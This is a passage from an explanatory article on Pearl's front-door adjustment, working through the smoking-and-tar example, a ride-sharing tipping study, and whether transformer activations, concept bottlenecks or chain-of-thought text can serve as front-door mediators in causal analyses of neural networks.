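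Pearl pointed out that this goes against a common warning in statistics never to adjust for a variable that the treatment affects. The warning is sound for ordinary adjustment, because comparing smokers and non-smokers with equal amounts of tar would remove the effect being estimated. The front-door formula instead treats tar as the outcome in one step and the cause in the other.

Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, examined which conditions the formula needs. They found that it is still correct for some graphs that violate the second condition, the third or both. The first condition is necessary, because if any directed path bypasses the mediator, the formula is wrong for some set of probabilities consistent with the graph. Their proof considers the extreme case where that path is the only connection left. Tar is then unrelated to smoking and cancer,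 so the formula returns the overall cancer rate for every value of x. The estimated effect of smoking is therefore zero, even though smoking causes cancer through the other path.

### Smoking and tar

Pearl used a table of invented data to show how much the front-door formula can change an estimate. In the table, half the population smokes, and 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

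| Group | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers, no tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers, tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers, no tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers, tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Smoking looks very harmful. The cancer rate is 85.25% among smokers (0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 90) and 9.75% among non-smokers (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5). Tar looks nearly as harmful, with a cancer rate of 81% among people who have it and 14% among people who don't.

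But within each smoking group, people with tar have *less* cancer. The second step of the derivation averages over smokers and non-smokers in equal parts, because each is half the population:

```
P(cancer | do(tar))        = 0.5 × 5%  + 0.5 × 85% = 45%
P(cancer | do(no tar))     = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

P(cancer | do(smoke))      = 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50% = 45.25%
P(cancer | do(not smoke))  = 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.75%
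```

Smoking now lowers the cancer rate by 4.5 points. (The blog post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference*, which works through the same table, rounds the two rates to 0.45 and 0.50.)

An example shows how this could be true. Suppose that everyone with the gene smokes and nobody else does. Carriers have a cancer rate of 90% without tar and 85% with it, and for everyone else the rates are 10% and 5%. If the whole population smoked, the rate would be 85.25% among carriers and 5.25% among the rest, which averages to 45.25%. If nobody smoked, the rates would be 89.75% and 9.75%, which average to 49.75%. The gene accounts for the large gap in the raw data, and tar is slightly protective.

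Pearl said that he had chosen the numbers to support the genotype theory and that he expected real data to refute it. *Causal Inference in Statistics* uses a different invented table, which leads to the opposite conclusion. There, about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have cancer, so smoking looks protective, but tar raises the rate by five points in both groups. The front-door formula gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if no one did.

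Both calculations depend heavily on smokers without tar and non-smokers with it, who together make up only 5% of the population. Pearl noted that this makes the estimate inefficient.

### Why applications are rare

The conditions are hard to satisfy together because the mediator has to carry the treatment's whole effect but also vary for reasons unrelated to the confounder. According to Pearl, finding such a mediator requires looking inside a stable mechanism that is fairly isolated from its surroundings. He thought such mediators might be scarce in social and economic settings.

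The statisticians whose comments appeared with Pearl's 1995 paper had similar doubts. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that situations where one could assume the conditions with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin criticized the smoking example because smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution also puts tar in their lungs. This opens the back-door path smoking ← city → tar and violates the second condition.

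Paul Rosenbaum gave an example in which front-door reasoning contradicts a randomized trial. The Coronary Drug Project compared clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood lipids, with a placebo and found similar total mortality in the two groups. The amount of the drug taken looks like an ideal mediator, because a drug can only work if the patient takes it. In the clofibrate group, five-year mortality was 15% among patients who took their pills reliably and 25% among those who did not, so front-door reasoning would imply that the drug saves lives. In the placebo group, the figures were 15% and 28%. Patients who take pills reliably seem to differ from other patients in ways that affect survival, which violates the third condition.

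No one could have found the mistake from the clofibrate group's own records. Pearl accepted that observational studies usually can't test the assumptions in a causal graph. But he replied that science would get nowhere if every study had to re-test all its assumptions, and that one study's conclusions should be able to serve as assumptions in the next.

Almost thirty years later, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, knew of only two published applications in the social sciences. Glynn and Kashin wrote both, and acknowledged that the conditions did not fully hold in either.

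### Tips on shared rides

Bellemare and colleagues set out to provide an application where the conditions hold, using records of about 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Riders could authorize the app to pair them with another passenger in return for a lower fare, and they did so on 19.5% of rides. Riders tipped on 8.7% of those rides and 20.4% of the others. Many drivers believe that sharing reduces tips, but people who choose a cheaper ride may tip less whether or not they share it.

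In this study, the treatment is authorizing a shared ride, the mediator is actually sharing it, and the unobserved confounder is frugality. About 30% of riders who authorized sharing rode alone because the app found no match. Whether it finds one depends on who else nearby is going the same way. The study therefore compares rides between the same two areas in the same two-hour slot, and argues that within each group, getting a match is unrelated to the rider's frugality.

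With controls for time, place and fare, an ordinary regression estimates that authorizing a shared ride lowers the chance of a tip by 6.28 percentage points. Authorizing raises the chance of a shared ride by 67.7 points, and sharing lowers the chance of a tip by 1.15 points among riders who made the same choice about authorizing. The front-door estimate is the product of these two effects, −0.78 points. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in tipping comes from who chooses to share. In a simulation where the true effect was 0.25, the front-door method gave 0.254, while a regression that ignored the confounder gave 0.454.

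Overlap fails in the ride data because riders who don't authorize sharing never share. We can't estimate how a shared ride would affect their tipping, so the result applies only to riders who authorized sharing.

Full mediation is the more doubtful condition. When the regression includes both authorizing and sharing, authorizing keeps a coefficient of −5.50 points, which together with the −0.78 makes up the original −6.28. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the 5.50 points to frugal customers, which requires assuming that authorizing affects the tip only through sharing. The fare could be an obvious alternative route, since choosing to share lowers the price and many people tip a percentage of it. They treat the fare as a reason for the choice and control for it. Without that control, the front-door estimate grows to −1.41 points, still far smaller than the −8.12 from the corresponding ordinary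 regression.

### When a direct path remains

The −0.78 points can still have a causal meaning if authorizing does affect tips by another route. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, proved that when a direct path remains, the front-door formula correctly measures a kind of indirect effect. They call it the population intervention indirect effect (PIIE). For a treatment that people either have (1) or don't have (0), it is

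PIIE = E[Y] − E[Y(X, M(0))]

The second term, E[Y(X, M(0))], is the average outcome if everyone kept their actual treatment but had the mediator value they would have had without treatment. The front-door formula with x = 0 gives this term. When there is no direct path, Y(X, M(0)) is the same as Y(0), the outcome without treatment, and the formula recovers Pearl's result.

For untreated people the two terms are equal, so only treated people contribute to the difference. For them it is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the NIE, the quantity that noising computes in a network. The PIIE is therefore the average NIE among the treated multiplied by the share of people who are treated. Confounding between treatment and outcome doesn't bias the PIIE because the comparison is entirely among treated people. A researcher can learn how a different mediator value would affect smokers by comparing smokers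 with different amounts of tar. The total effect also requires knowing what would have happened to smokers if they had never smoked, and a researcher can't learn that from non-smokers if they differ genetically from smokers.

The data in Pearl's table cannot distinguish two cases. If there is no gene and smoking causes cancer mainly by some route other than tar, smoking raises the cancer rate from 9.75% to 85.25%. If the gene exists and smoking affects cancer only through tar, smoking lowers the rate from 49.75% to 45.25%. The total effect could therefore be +75.5 or −4.5 points. The PIIE is −2.25 points in both cases, because the population's cancer rate would rise from 47.5% to 49.75% if everyone kept their smoking habits but had a non-smoker's chance of tar.

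Fulcher and colleagues drop full mediation, but they still need overlap and an unconfounded mediator. Their no-confounding assumption takes a cross-world form that no experiment can guarantee, whereas Pearl's original criterion requires no cross-world assumption.

They applied the result to 4,102 women in a maternal health program in Zanzibar. Health workers used an app that classed 18% of the women as high-risk and recommended how much each woman should save for the delivery, usually more if her risk was high. Poverty might influence both a woman's risk category and her savings, and the program had not recorded most socio-economic factors. But the app calculated the recommendation from known inputs, so confounding of the mediator was less of a concern. The women saved $14.09 on average. A simple set of regression models gave a PIIE of 22 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 30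 cents. A more robust estimator, which remains valid if either the mediator model or the treatment and outcome models are wrong, gave 14 cents, with an interval from −3 to 32. Fulcher and colleagues found no significant difference between the estimators and concluded that the recommendations did affect savings, although the robust estimate is also compatible with no effect.

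## Whether a hidden layer can satisfy the front-door conditions

In the Chicago study, Bellemare and colleagues had to argue that authorizing a shared ride affects the tip only through sharing. In a transformer, the corresponding assumption can be checked in the code, which specifies every route from the prompt to the output. Most parts of the network intercept only some of those routes. A few intercept all of them, but these have problems with overlap or with the second front-door condition.

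### Which parts of a network intercept every path

An attention head contributes only one term to the residual stream. Later layers also receive what the embeddings, the other heads and the MLP blocks have added, so the prompt has directed paths to the output that avoid the head, and the first front-door condition fails. The condition also fails for a neuron, an MLP block or a single direction in activation space, for the same reason. Even all the heads in a layer together don't satisfy it, because the residual stream also carries information from earlier layers around them.

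Patching can test whether M intercepts every path from the prompt to the output. If M does, setting it to its contrast-prompt value in the clean run must produce the contrast run's output, so Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a'). In the toy model Y = M + B + MB, noising M gave an output of 1 instead of the contrast run's 0 because the bypass B kept its clean value. A component that passes the test on one pair of prompts may still fail on another, because an open path doesn't necessarily affect the output for every pair.

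The mediator in the front-door criterion can also be a set of variables. The whole residual stream at one layer, over all token positions, always intercepts every path, because the rest of the forward pass uses nothing else from the prompt. Such a set is called a full cut. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use these cuts to define what it would mean for a network to contain a model of the world. They point out that in a network with residual connections, the cut has to come after the output of a layer's heads and MLP block is added to the stream, because that output alone is not a cut. With 4,096 numbers per position, a full cut for a 20-token prompt contains 81,920 numbers.

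The last position is the only one that can attend to every token, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the "natural locus" for any computation that depends on the full input. But using only the last position as the mediator would miss other routes from the prompt to the output. Suppose we copy the last position's stream from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run after layer 10. In layer 11, the heads at the last position attend again to the earlier positions, which still carry information about the Colosseum.

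Li and colleagues discuss an experiment where this mattered, using Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers edited its activations at the last position to represent a different board, and checked whether the model's next move changed to suit that board. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several layers worked better. Li and colleagues explain that after a single edit, unedited information from earlier positions reaches later layers.

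The hidden state at the last position intercepts every path from the prompt to the next token only after the final layer, because no later attention heads can bring in information from other positions. At an earlier layer, the cut must include the hidden states at all positions, and even then it intercepts every path only for the next token. When the model generates a longer reply, the early layers at each new position attend to the early layers at the prompt's positions, which bypasses a cut made at a higher layer, so the cut must include the new positions too.

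### When the treatment is the whole prompt

Whether the other conditions hold depends on what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is the whole prompt and the mediator is a full cut, all three front-door conditions hold. The cut intercepts every directed path from the prompt to the output. There is no open back-door path from the prompt to the activations, because whoever wrote the prompt can influence the activations only through the text. Any back-door path from the activations to the output runs through the prompt, so holding the prompt fixed blocks it.

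For the same reason, nothing confounds the prompt and the output. The effect of replacing one prompt with another is the difference between the outputs of two ordinary runs, so the front-door formula is not needed to identify it.

The front-door formula would not work anyway, because the prompt fully determines the activations, so overlap fails, as it did for the mediation formula. The proofs in *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula* (2018) and in Wu and Robeva both assume overlap.

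Pearl's smoking table shows what goes wrong. Suppose that 100% of smokers and 0% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, instead of 95% and 5%. Half the population then consists of smokers with tar, whose cancer rate is 85%, and the other half of non-smokers without tar, whose rate is 10%. The other two groups are empty, and the front-door formula becomes

```
P(cancer | do(smoke))     = 0.5 × P(cancer | tar, non-smoker) + 0.5 × 85%
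P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × P(cancer | no tar, smoker)
```

Each line contains the cancer rate of a group with nobody in it. If those rates were 5% and 90%, as in the original table, smoking would lower the cancer rate from 50% to 45%. If they were 85% and 10%, so that only tar mattered, smoking would raise it from 10% to 85%. The data fit both cases equally well. If each unknown rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, the effect can be anywhere from −12.5 to +87.5 points, the same range a researcher would get without measuring tar.

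In a transformer, the empty groups are the Colosseum prompt with the Louvre prompt's activations and the reverse. Choosing a smaller mediator, such as a single head, doesn't help, because the prompt fixes its output just as it fixes the whole stream. A component that gave the same output on every prompt would leave no groups empty, but it would not mediate anything.

A general result in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) leads to the same conclusion. The paper studies variables that are fully determined by their direct causes, and notes that the usual positivity assumptions can contradict this kind of dependence. It also shows that a researcher can remove such a variable from the graph by substituting its function wherever it appears. If the variable is an observed intermediate one, its direct causes are also observed, and no positivity assumption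 involves it, removing it doesn't change which effects the data can identify. Removing a fully determined mediator from the front-door graph leaves an arrow from treatment to outcome and an unobserved confounder of the two. The effect is not identifiable in that graph, so it was not identifiable with the mediator either. In some other graphs, knowing that a variable is fully determined does make an effect identifiable, and the paper gives examples.

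For a full cut, mediation reduces to function composition. If g is the part of the network below the cut and h is the part above it, then M = g(x) and Y = h(M), so Y = h(g(x)). Patching the cut gives Y(a, M(a')) = h(g(a')), which is Y(a'). The NIE and the PIE therefore both equal the total effect, and the direct effects and the interaction effect are zero. This is true at every layer from the embeddings to the last, and it would also be true of a network with random weights. A finding that layer 40 mediates 100% of a prompt's effect is therefore correct but doesn't distinguish layer 40 from any other layer.

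### When the treatment is one feature of the prompt

Researchers are usually interested in one property of a text. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask how much the tone of an email, polite or rude, affects how quickly the writer gets a reply. For a language model, the treatment could be the tone of a user's message and the outcome some property of the answer. Many different messages are polite, so the treatment no longer determines the activations, and overlap may hold.

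The difficulty now is the second condition, which rules out open back-door paths from treatment to mediator. In ordinary text, tone correlates with topic, length and writing skill, which also affect the activations. This creates the path tone ← writer's habits → length → activations.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Half of the messages are polite. Of the polite messages, 80% are long, compared with 20% of the rude ones. The model gives long answers to long messages and short answers to short ones, and its answers don't depend on tone at all. The mediator is an activation that registers only whether the message is long. Every combination of tone and activation occurs, so overlap holds, and the front-door formula gives

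```
P(long answer | do(polite)) = 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%
P(long answer | do(rude))   = 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%
```

The estimated effect of politeness is 60 points, but the true effect is zero. A plain comparison of polite and rude messages also gives 60 points, so the formula has removed none of the confounding. The weaker conditions that Wu and Robeva proved sufficient would not justify the formula here either, because they still rule out an open back-door path from treatment to mediator.

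The experimenter can fix this by writing a polite and a rude version of each message, with the same content and about the same length. Half of the messages in each group are then long. The front-door formula correctly gives 50% for both, but so does comparing the two groups directly. Making the other content independent of tone removes the confounding, so the front-door formula is no longer needed.

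A full cut makes the conflict between the conditions worse. Everything in the prompt that affects the output has to pass through the cut, so it carries the full effects of both the treatment and the correlated content that confounds it.

A researcher could also record each message's content apart from its tone. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that the front-door assumptions need only hold within groups that share the same observed characteristics, so the researcher could group messages by that content. If each group then contains only one polite and one rude version, tone determines the activation within the group, and overlap fails again.

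Gui and Veitch address a similar problem with a form of back-door adjustment, which doesn't use a mediator. Adjusting for the whole text would deal with every confounder in it, but the whole text also reveals whether the message is polite, so no text occurs with both tones. They instead train a language model to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if the text were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for these two predictions. They aim to keep the confounding content and discard whatever indicates only the tone. This still requires both tones to occur among texts with the same confounding content.

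A direction in activation space would satisfy all the front-door conditions if it carried the whole effect of politeness, was not influenced by the message's length, and varied for some unrelated reason that affected the output only through that direction. That reason might be whether the writer chose "please" or "kindly". The choice of word would then have the same role as the app's failure to find a match in the Chicago study. This is possible in principle, but to confirm it, a researcher would have to change tone, length and wording separately and rerun the model each time. Changing the tone alone already measures the effect of politeness.

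### Different prompts, different activations

Overlap held in the message-length example because the activation carried so little information. It took the same value for long messages whether they were polite or rude. A theorem rules this out for mediators that carry more information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. "Almost surely" refers to a network's random initial weights. Some weights would give two prompts the same activation, but the probability of drawing them is zero.

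The proof has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-position activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning roughly that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that separate the two prompts. For instance, they can make one head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give a collision with probability zero.
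3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs. They found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the 10 prompts with the closest activations, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. Their algorithm SipIt recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every position by finding the token that matches each position in turn. It reconstructed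 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

When the treatment is the whole prompt, injectivity adds little, because overlap already fails when the prompt determines the activation. It matters when the treatment is a single feature, such as whether the message is polite or rude. Each last-position activation comes from only one prompt, so an activation that occurs with a polite message never occurs with a rude one. The same is true of a full cut, because the last-position activation is computed from it. With either as the mediator, overlap fails even in a perfectly balanced set of prompts.

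Nikolaou and colleagues write that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". This is reasonable for probing, since missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. But injectivity is an obstacle to front-door adjustment, and it doesn't show that the last position intercepts every path. The last position's activation already identifies the prompt after the first layer, yet later layers still use the other positions. And a difference of 0.001 can identify a prompt without noticeably affecting the output.

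The theorem has two limits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the operations inside a transformer are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, so models are invertible only when restricted to actual inputs. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore produce the same vector on real hardware. This isn't enough to satisfy the overlap condition, which requires every activation to occur with both tones.

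A statistician could instead treat nearby activations as equivalent. Polite and rude messages may well produce similar activations, which the statistician could compare. The result depends on the assumption that small differences between activations don't affect the output. A researcher can test this assumption by patching.

### Sampling, dropout and added noise

These overlap failures depend on the forward pass being deterministic. Sampling happens after the last layer, so it makes the next token random but not the activations used to predict it. In a longer reply, later activations do vary between runs on the same prompt, because they depend on the tokens already sampled. The sampled text can then serve as a mediator that the prompt doesn't fully determine.

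Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. If it stays on, the same prompt gives different activations in different runs. But overlap requires every prompt to have the same set of possible activations, and there is no reason to expect dropout to produce this.

Dropout can also violate the third front-door condition when the mediator is a single head. A random zero in an earlier layer changes both the head's input and the stream that runs past the head, so it is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Holding the prompt fixed doesn't block this back-door path. A full cut avoids the problem, because earlier random zeros can reach the output only through the cut.

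An experimenter could create overlap by adding Gaussian noise to the activations, which makes any activation possible on any prompt. But *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on the injectivity theorem to prove that adding a randomly drawn vector to the activations almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are only countably many points in a continuous space. An experimenter who can add noise to the mediator can also set it directly, which makes the front-door formula unnecessary.

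### A network built to have no bypass

Researchers can add a mediator that intercepts every path from input to output, rather than look for one already in the network. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with CCW-Net, a wrapper around a trained network whose weights stay fixed. An encoder turns the network's last hidden layer, Z, into a set of vectors, M, one for each human-readable concept in a list, such as "climb" or "left turn". Each vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction indicates how the concept is expressed. A new output layer takes only these vectors as input. The causal graph is X → Z → M → Ŷ, with no arrow from Z to the output Ŷ, so the direct effect is zero by design.

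Rountree and colleagues use mediation analysis, not the front-door formula, to measure each concept's share of the effect. They allow each stage to have its own random noise, as with dropout or a policy that chooses its actions at random. They prove that if the output layer's noise is independent of the input and of all earlier noise, then nothing confounds the concept vectors and the output, or formally, Ŷ(m) ⊥ M | X. This holds because once the concept vectors are set to m, the output depends only on the output layer's noise, which is independent of the values the concept vectors would otherwise have taken.

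Rountree and colleagues list overlap as an assumption, and their design does not guarantee it. Their encoder is deterministic, so each input gives exactly one set of concept vectors. During training, they use a generative model to produce the vector an input might have had if a concept had been present instead of absent, or the reverse. The data don't contain the same input with the opposite label, so the generative model has to extrapolate from other inputs. For their main evaluation, they combine concept vectors from similar test inputs, which in effect assumes that similar inputs are interchangeable. Both groups being compared should contain inputs within a set distance of the one under study. If a group has none, the method uses the nearest input available.

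They tested the wrapper on a simulated aircraft following another, a driving game and photographs of birds, but not on a language model. The main measure is the share of the effect on the output that passes through concepts labeled as present. They also trained some versions with "alignment" losses, which penalize the network when absent concepts affect the output or when the present ones don't account for it. They compared the wrapper with CW-Net, an earlier wrapper, on the first two tasks and with a standard concept bottleneck model on the birds.

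| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without alignment losses | Comparison model | Share if spread evenly over concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (4 concepts, 2 present) | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Driving (3 concepts, 1 present) | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Birds (112 concepts, about 7 present) | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% | about 6% |

Most of the improvement over the comparison models comes from the architecture, and less from the alignment losses. The comparison models also predict their concepts accurately. CW-Net identifies the aircraft concepts correctly 91% and 98% of the time, yet its effects are spread as if the labels made no difference. The bird figures come from a simpler test in which the researchers set each concept to absent in turn.

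The wrapper can reduce accuracy. In the driving game, the version in the table has an error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both complete the task. That version represents each concept with a single number. A variant with 16 numbers per concept and a wider encoder reduces the error to 0.0025, but the share passing through the present concept falls to 75.3%. On the aircraft task, however, 16 numbers per concept do better than one on both measures.

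Concept vectors that intercept every path can still contain information that their labels don't describe. With the wider encoder, making 10% of the aircraft training labels wrong reduced the share of the effect passing through the present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. A placebo concept that Rountree and colleagues added to the aircraft task carried 28.2% of the effect in the network trained with the alignment losses and 98.2% in the one trained without them. Because all information about the input must pass through the concept vectors, the network can use any of them to carry it, including one whose label is irrelevant to the task.

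## Front-door adjustment with representations, written reasoning and replies as mediators

Since 2021, several groups have used the front-door formula to design or prompt neural networks. The earlier systems use a network's attention as the mediator, and the later ones use the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The groups usually aim to improve accuracy when misleading correlations in the training data no longer hold, rather than to explain the network.

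### Attention as the mediator

*Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a common mistake in image captioning. Training photographs show many people riding horses, so a model given a picture of a person driving a carriage may attend to the person and the horse and write "riding". Yang and colleagues treat the common sense behind this correlation as an unobserved confounder of the image and the caption, and use the information that attention selects from the image as the mediator.

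The front-door formula averages over the mediator values that the current image can produce, and then over all the images in the population. Ordinary attention already computes a weighted average of the current image's regions, which serves as the first average. For the second, the method adds another attention step over a dictionary of up to 500 vectors that summarize the training set. Running the predictor on every combination would be too slow, so the method averages the inputs and runs the predictor once. This shortcut is called the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM) approximation.

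The new module raised a transformer's captioning score on CIDEr-D, which compares generated captions with human ones, from 128.5 to 131.7. It also raised the accuracy of the gender words in those captions from 82% to 92%. In LXMERT, a larger pretrained model, it raised accuracy on questions about images from 72.18% to 73.04%. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) uses the same two kinds of attention for questions about video, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) uses front-door attention for agents that follow natural-language instructions.

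Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, predict personality scores from the images, sound and words in a video. They use back-door adjustment for age, gender and race, and front-door adjustment for unobserved factors such as a passing mood. The mediator is a weighted average of 64 learned vectors. The full model's accuracy was 0.9211 on one dataset and 0.9290 on another, compared with 0.9199 and 0.9169 for the best earlier model on each. Without the front-door module, accuracy fell to 0.9160 and 0.9194.

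These graphs are doubtful even before any approximation. If the outcome is a caption written by a person, the network's attention can't mediate it, because the person wrote it without the network. If the outcome is the network's own caption, attention can be a mediator, but common sense can't be a confounder, because with fixed weights the caption depends only on the image and any random sampling. In the transformer versions, residual connections also carry image features past the attention module, so the module doesn't intercept every path.

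Zhu and colleagues describe a setup that violates the second front-door condition. They write that unobserved confounders affect the mediator through the path X ← C → M, which is an open back-door path of the kind the condition rules out. The fuller graph that Yang and colleagues draw has a similar problem, because common sense also influences which objects a detector finds in the image, and attention then selects among those objects.

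Approximating the second average causes a separate problem. The formula weights other inputs by how common they are, whatever the current input is. In both systems, the attention weights depend on the current input, so the network can favor dictionary entries that resemble that input. In Pearl's smoking table, for example, the correct weights, half on smokers and half on non-smokers, give an effect of −4.5 percentage points. If the calculation for each group instead puts 80% of the weight on that group, the estimated effect becomes +43.5 points. If it puts all the weight there, the estimate becomes +75.5 points, the raw difference in cancer rates.

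With correct weights, the second average in the personality model would be the same vector for every video. The model adds this average to the mediator term, so it would shift every representation by the same amount. The average can therefore help distinguish one video from another only by departing from the formula.

The training objective also weakens the case for a causal interpretation. Zhu and colleagues minimize the squared difference between predicted and labeled scores. The function of the video that minimizes this error is the average label given the video, E[Y | X], which includes any confounding in the data.

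The modules may still be useful, because a summary of the training set gives the network something to compare its input with. In Yang and colleagues' captioning experiments, a dictionary that started from random vectors instead of cluster centers gave 1.3 of the 3.2 points of improvement.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency samples many such chains for the same question and takes the most common answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, replace that vote with a front-door estimate based on this graph:

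```
prompt → reasoning → answer
prompt ← bias from pretraining → answer
```

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 40 chains of reasoning and sort them into eight clusters of similar text. The size of each cluster estimates the probability of that line of reasoning.
2. For the most central chain in each cluster, search a training set for similar wrong reasoning. Put the closest examples in a new prompt, each with a wrong and a correct version.
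3. Ask the model ten times to improve the chain and give an answer.
4. Weight the 80 answers by cluster size and choose the one with the highest total.

They tested this on Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-3.5, with seven datasets covering mathematics, questions that require several documents, sentiment, logical inference and fact checking. The method beat self-consistency on all seven. With Llama 3, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 56.6% to 62.8% on harder algebra problems. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell 0.8 points on the original sentences but rose 5.2 points on versions altered to mislead models.

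*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that come with supporting documents. The documents may influence both the question and the reasoning, which would violate the front-door criterion's second condition. The researchers therefore use a conditional version of the criterion, which lets them block such back-door paths by holding the documents fixed.

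Their method scores an answer by altering the documents. The model lists the five entities most relevant to the question and invents a replacement for each. Each altered text uses four of the five replacements. The model then reasons again from each text, and the method selects the new reasoning chains that resemble the original one. The more often their answers differ from the original answer, the higher the score.

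One example question was about the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray*. Three of five sampled chains had the wrong actress and ended with the answer "Jaret", so self-consistency failed. The new method gave the correct answer, "Marie". Across four datasets, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 36.3% with self-consistency to 40.6% with the new method for Llama 3, and from 45.3% to 48.4% for GPT-3.5.

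This sensibly favors answers that depend on the documents over answers the model would give regardless. But the formula requires the probability of an answer given the reasoning, question and documents, not the share of answers that changed.

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor method, which uses short notes, called sketches, instead of full sentences as the mediator. A small classifier sorts the questions and helps determine whether to use the standard or the conditional formula. The method needs only nine sketches and 12 final answers per question. Li and colleagues tested it on Ministral 3B, Llama 3.1 (8B) and GPT-3.5, again with seven datasets. With Llama 3.1, it scored 79.7% on GSM8K, compared with 69.7% for Causal Prompting. With GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting scored higher on both GSM8K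 (84.2% to 81.5%) and commonsense questions (78.0% to 74.9%).

Written reasoning has three advantages over a hidden layer as a front-door mediator. The prompt doesn't fully determine the reasoning, because the reasoning is sampled. The reasoning is text, so anyone can read, record or replace it, even when the weights are secret. No hidden variable confounds the reasoning and the answer, because the answer depends only on the prompt, the reasoning and new random draws.

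Overlap is still incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used a sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so a chain about one arithmetic problem will usually have zero probability when the prompt is another problem.

Full mediation fails because the model's attention heads attend to the question as well as the written reasoning when it writes its answer, so the question can affect the answer directly. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that answers don't always follow from the written reasoning, and suggest that models sometimes follow a latent concept or implicit reasoning instead. The model computes this implicit reasoning from the prompt, so it lies on a second causal path from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning, and is not the confounder that Zhang and colleagues treat it as.

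Bias from pretraining also cannot be a confounder here, because the weights are the same for every question. If pretraining makes a model consistently wrong, the wrong answer is part of the prompt's real effect on that model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bias might also influence the reasoning, and say they left that arrow out of their causal graph to fit the criterion. Li and colleagues defend using a single confounder by observing that models often start reasoning correctly and fail at the last step, but a direct path from question to answer would explain this at least as well.

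Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, apply the method to sentences that imply an opinion without stating it. They first say that nobody can intervene on the prompt in this task, then say that intervening is feasible because they control the prompt's content. The second statement is correct, because running a model on a prompt is the intervention do(prompt). Counting the answers over many runs, as self-consistency already does, therefore estimates the causal effect directly.

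The simplified formulas lead to the same place. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both treat the question as a constant and drop the average over other questions. Without documents, this leaves

Σ_r P(r | q) P(answer | r, q) = P(answer | q)

where q is the question and r the reasoning. This is the ordinary distribution of answers. Keeping the average would mean attaching the reasoning about one question to many unrelated questions and recording the answers, which would hardly help anyone answer the original question.

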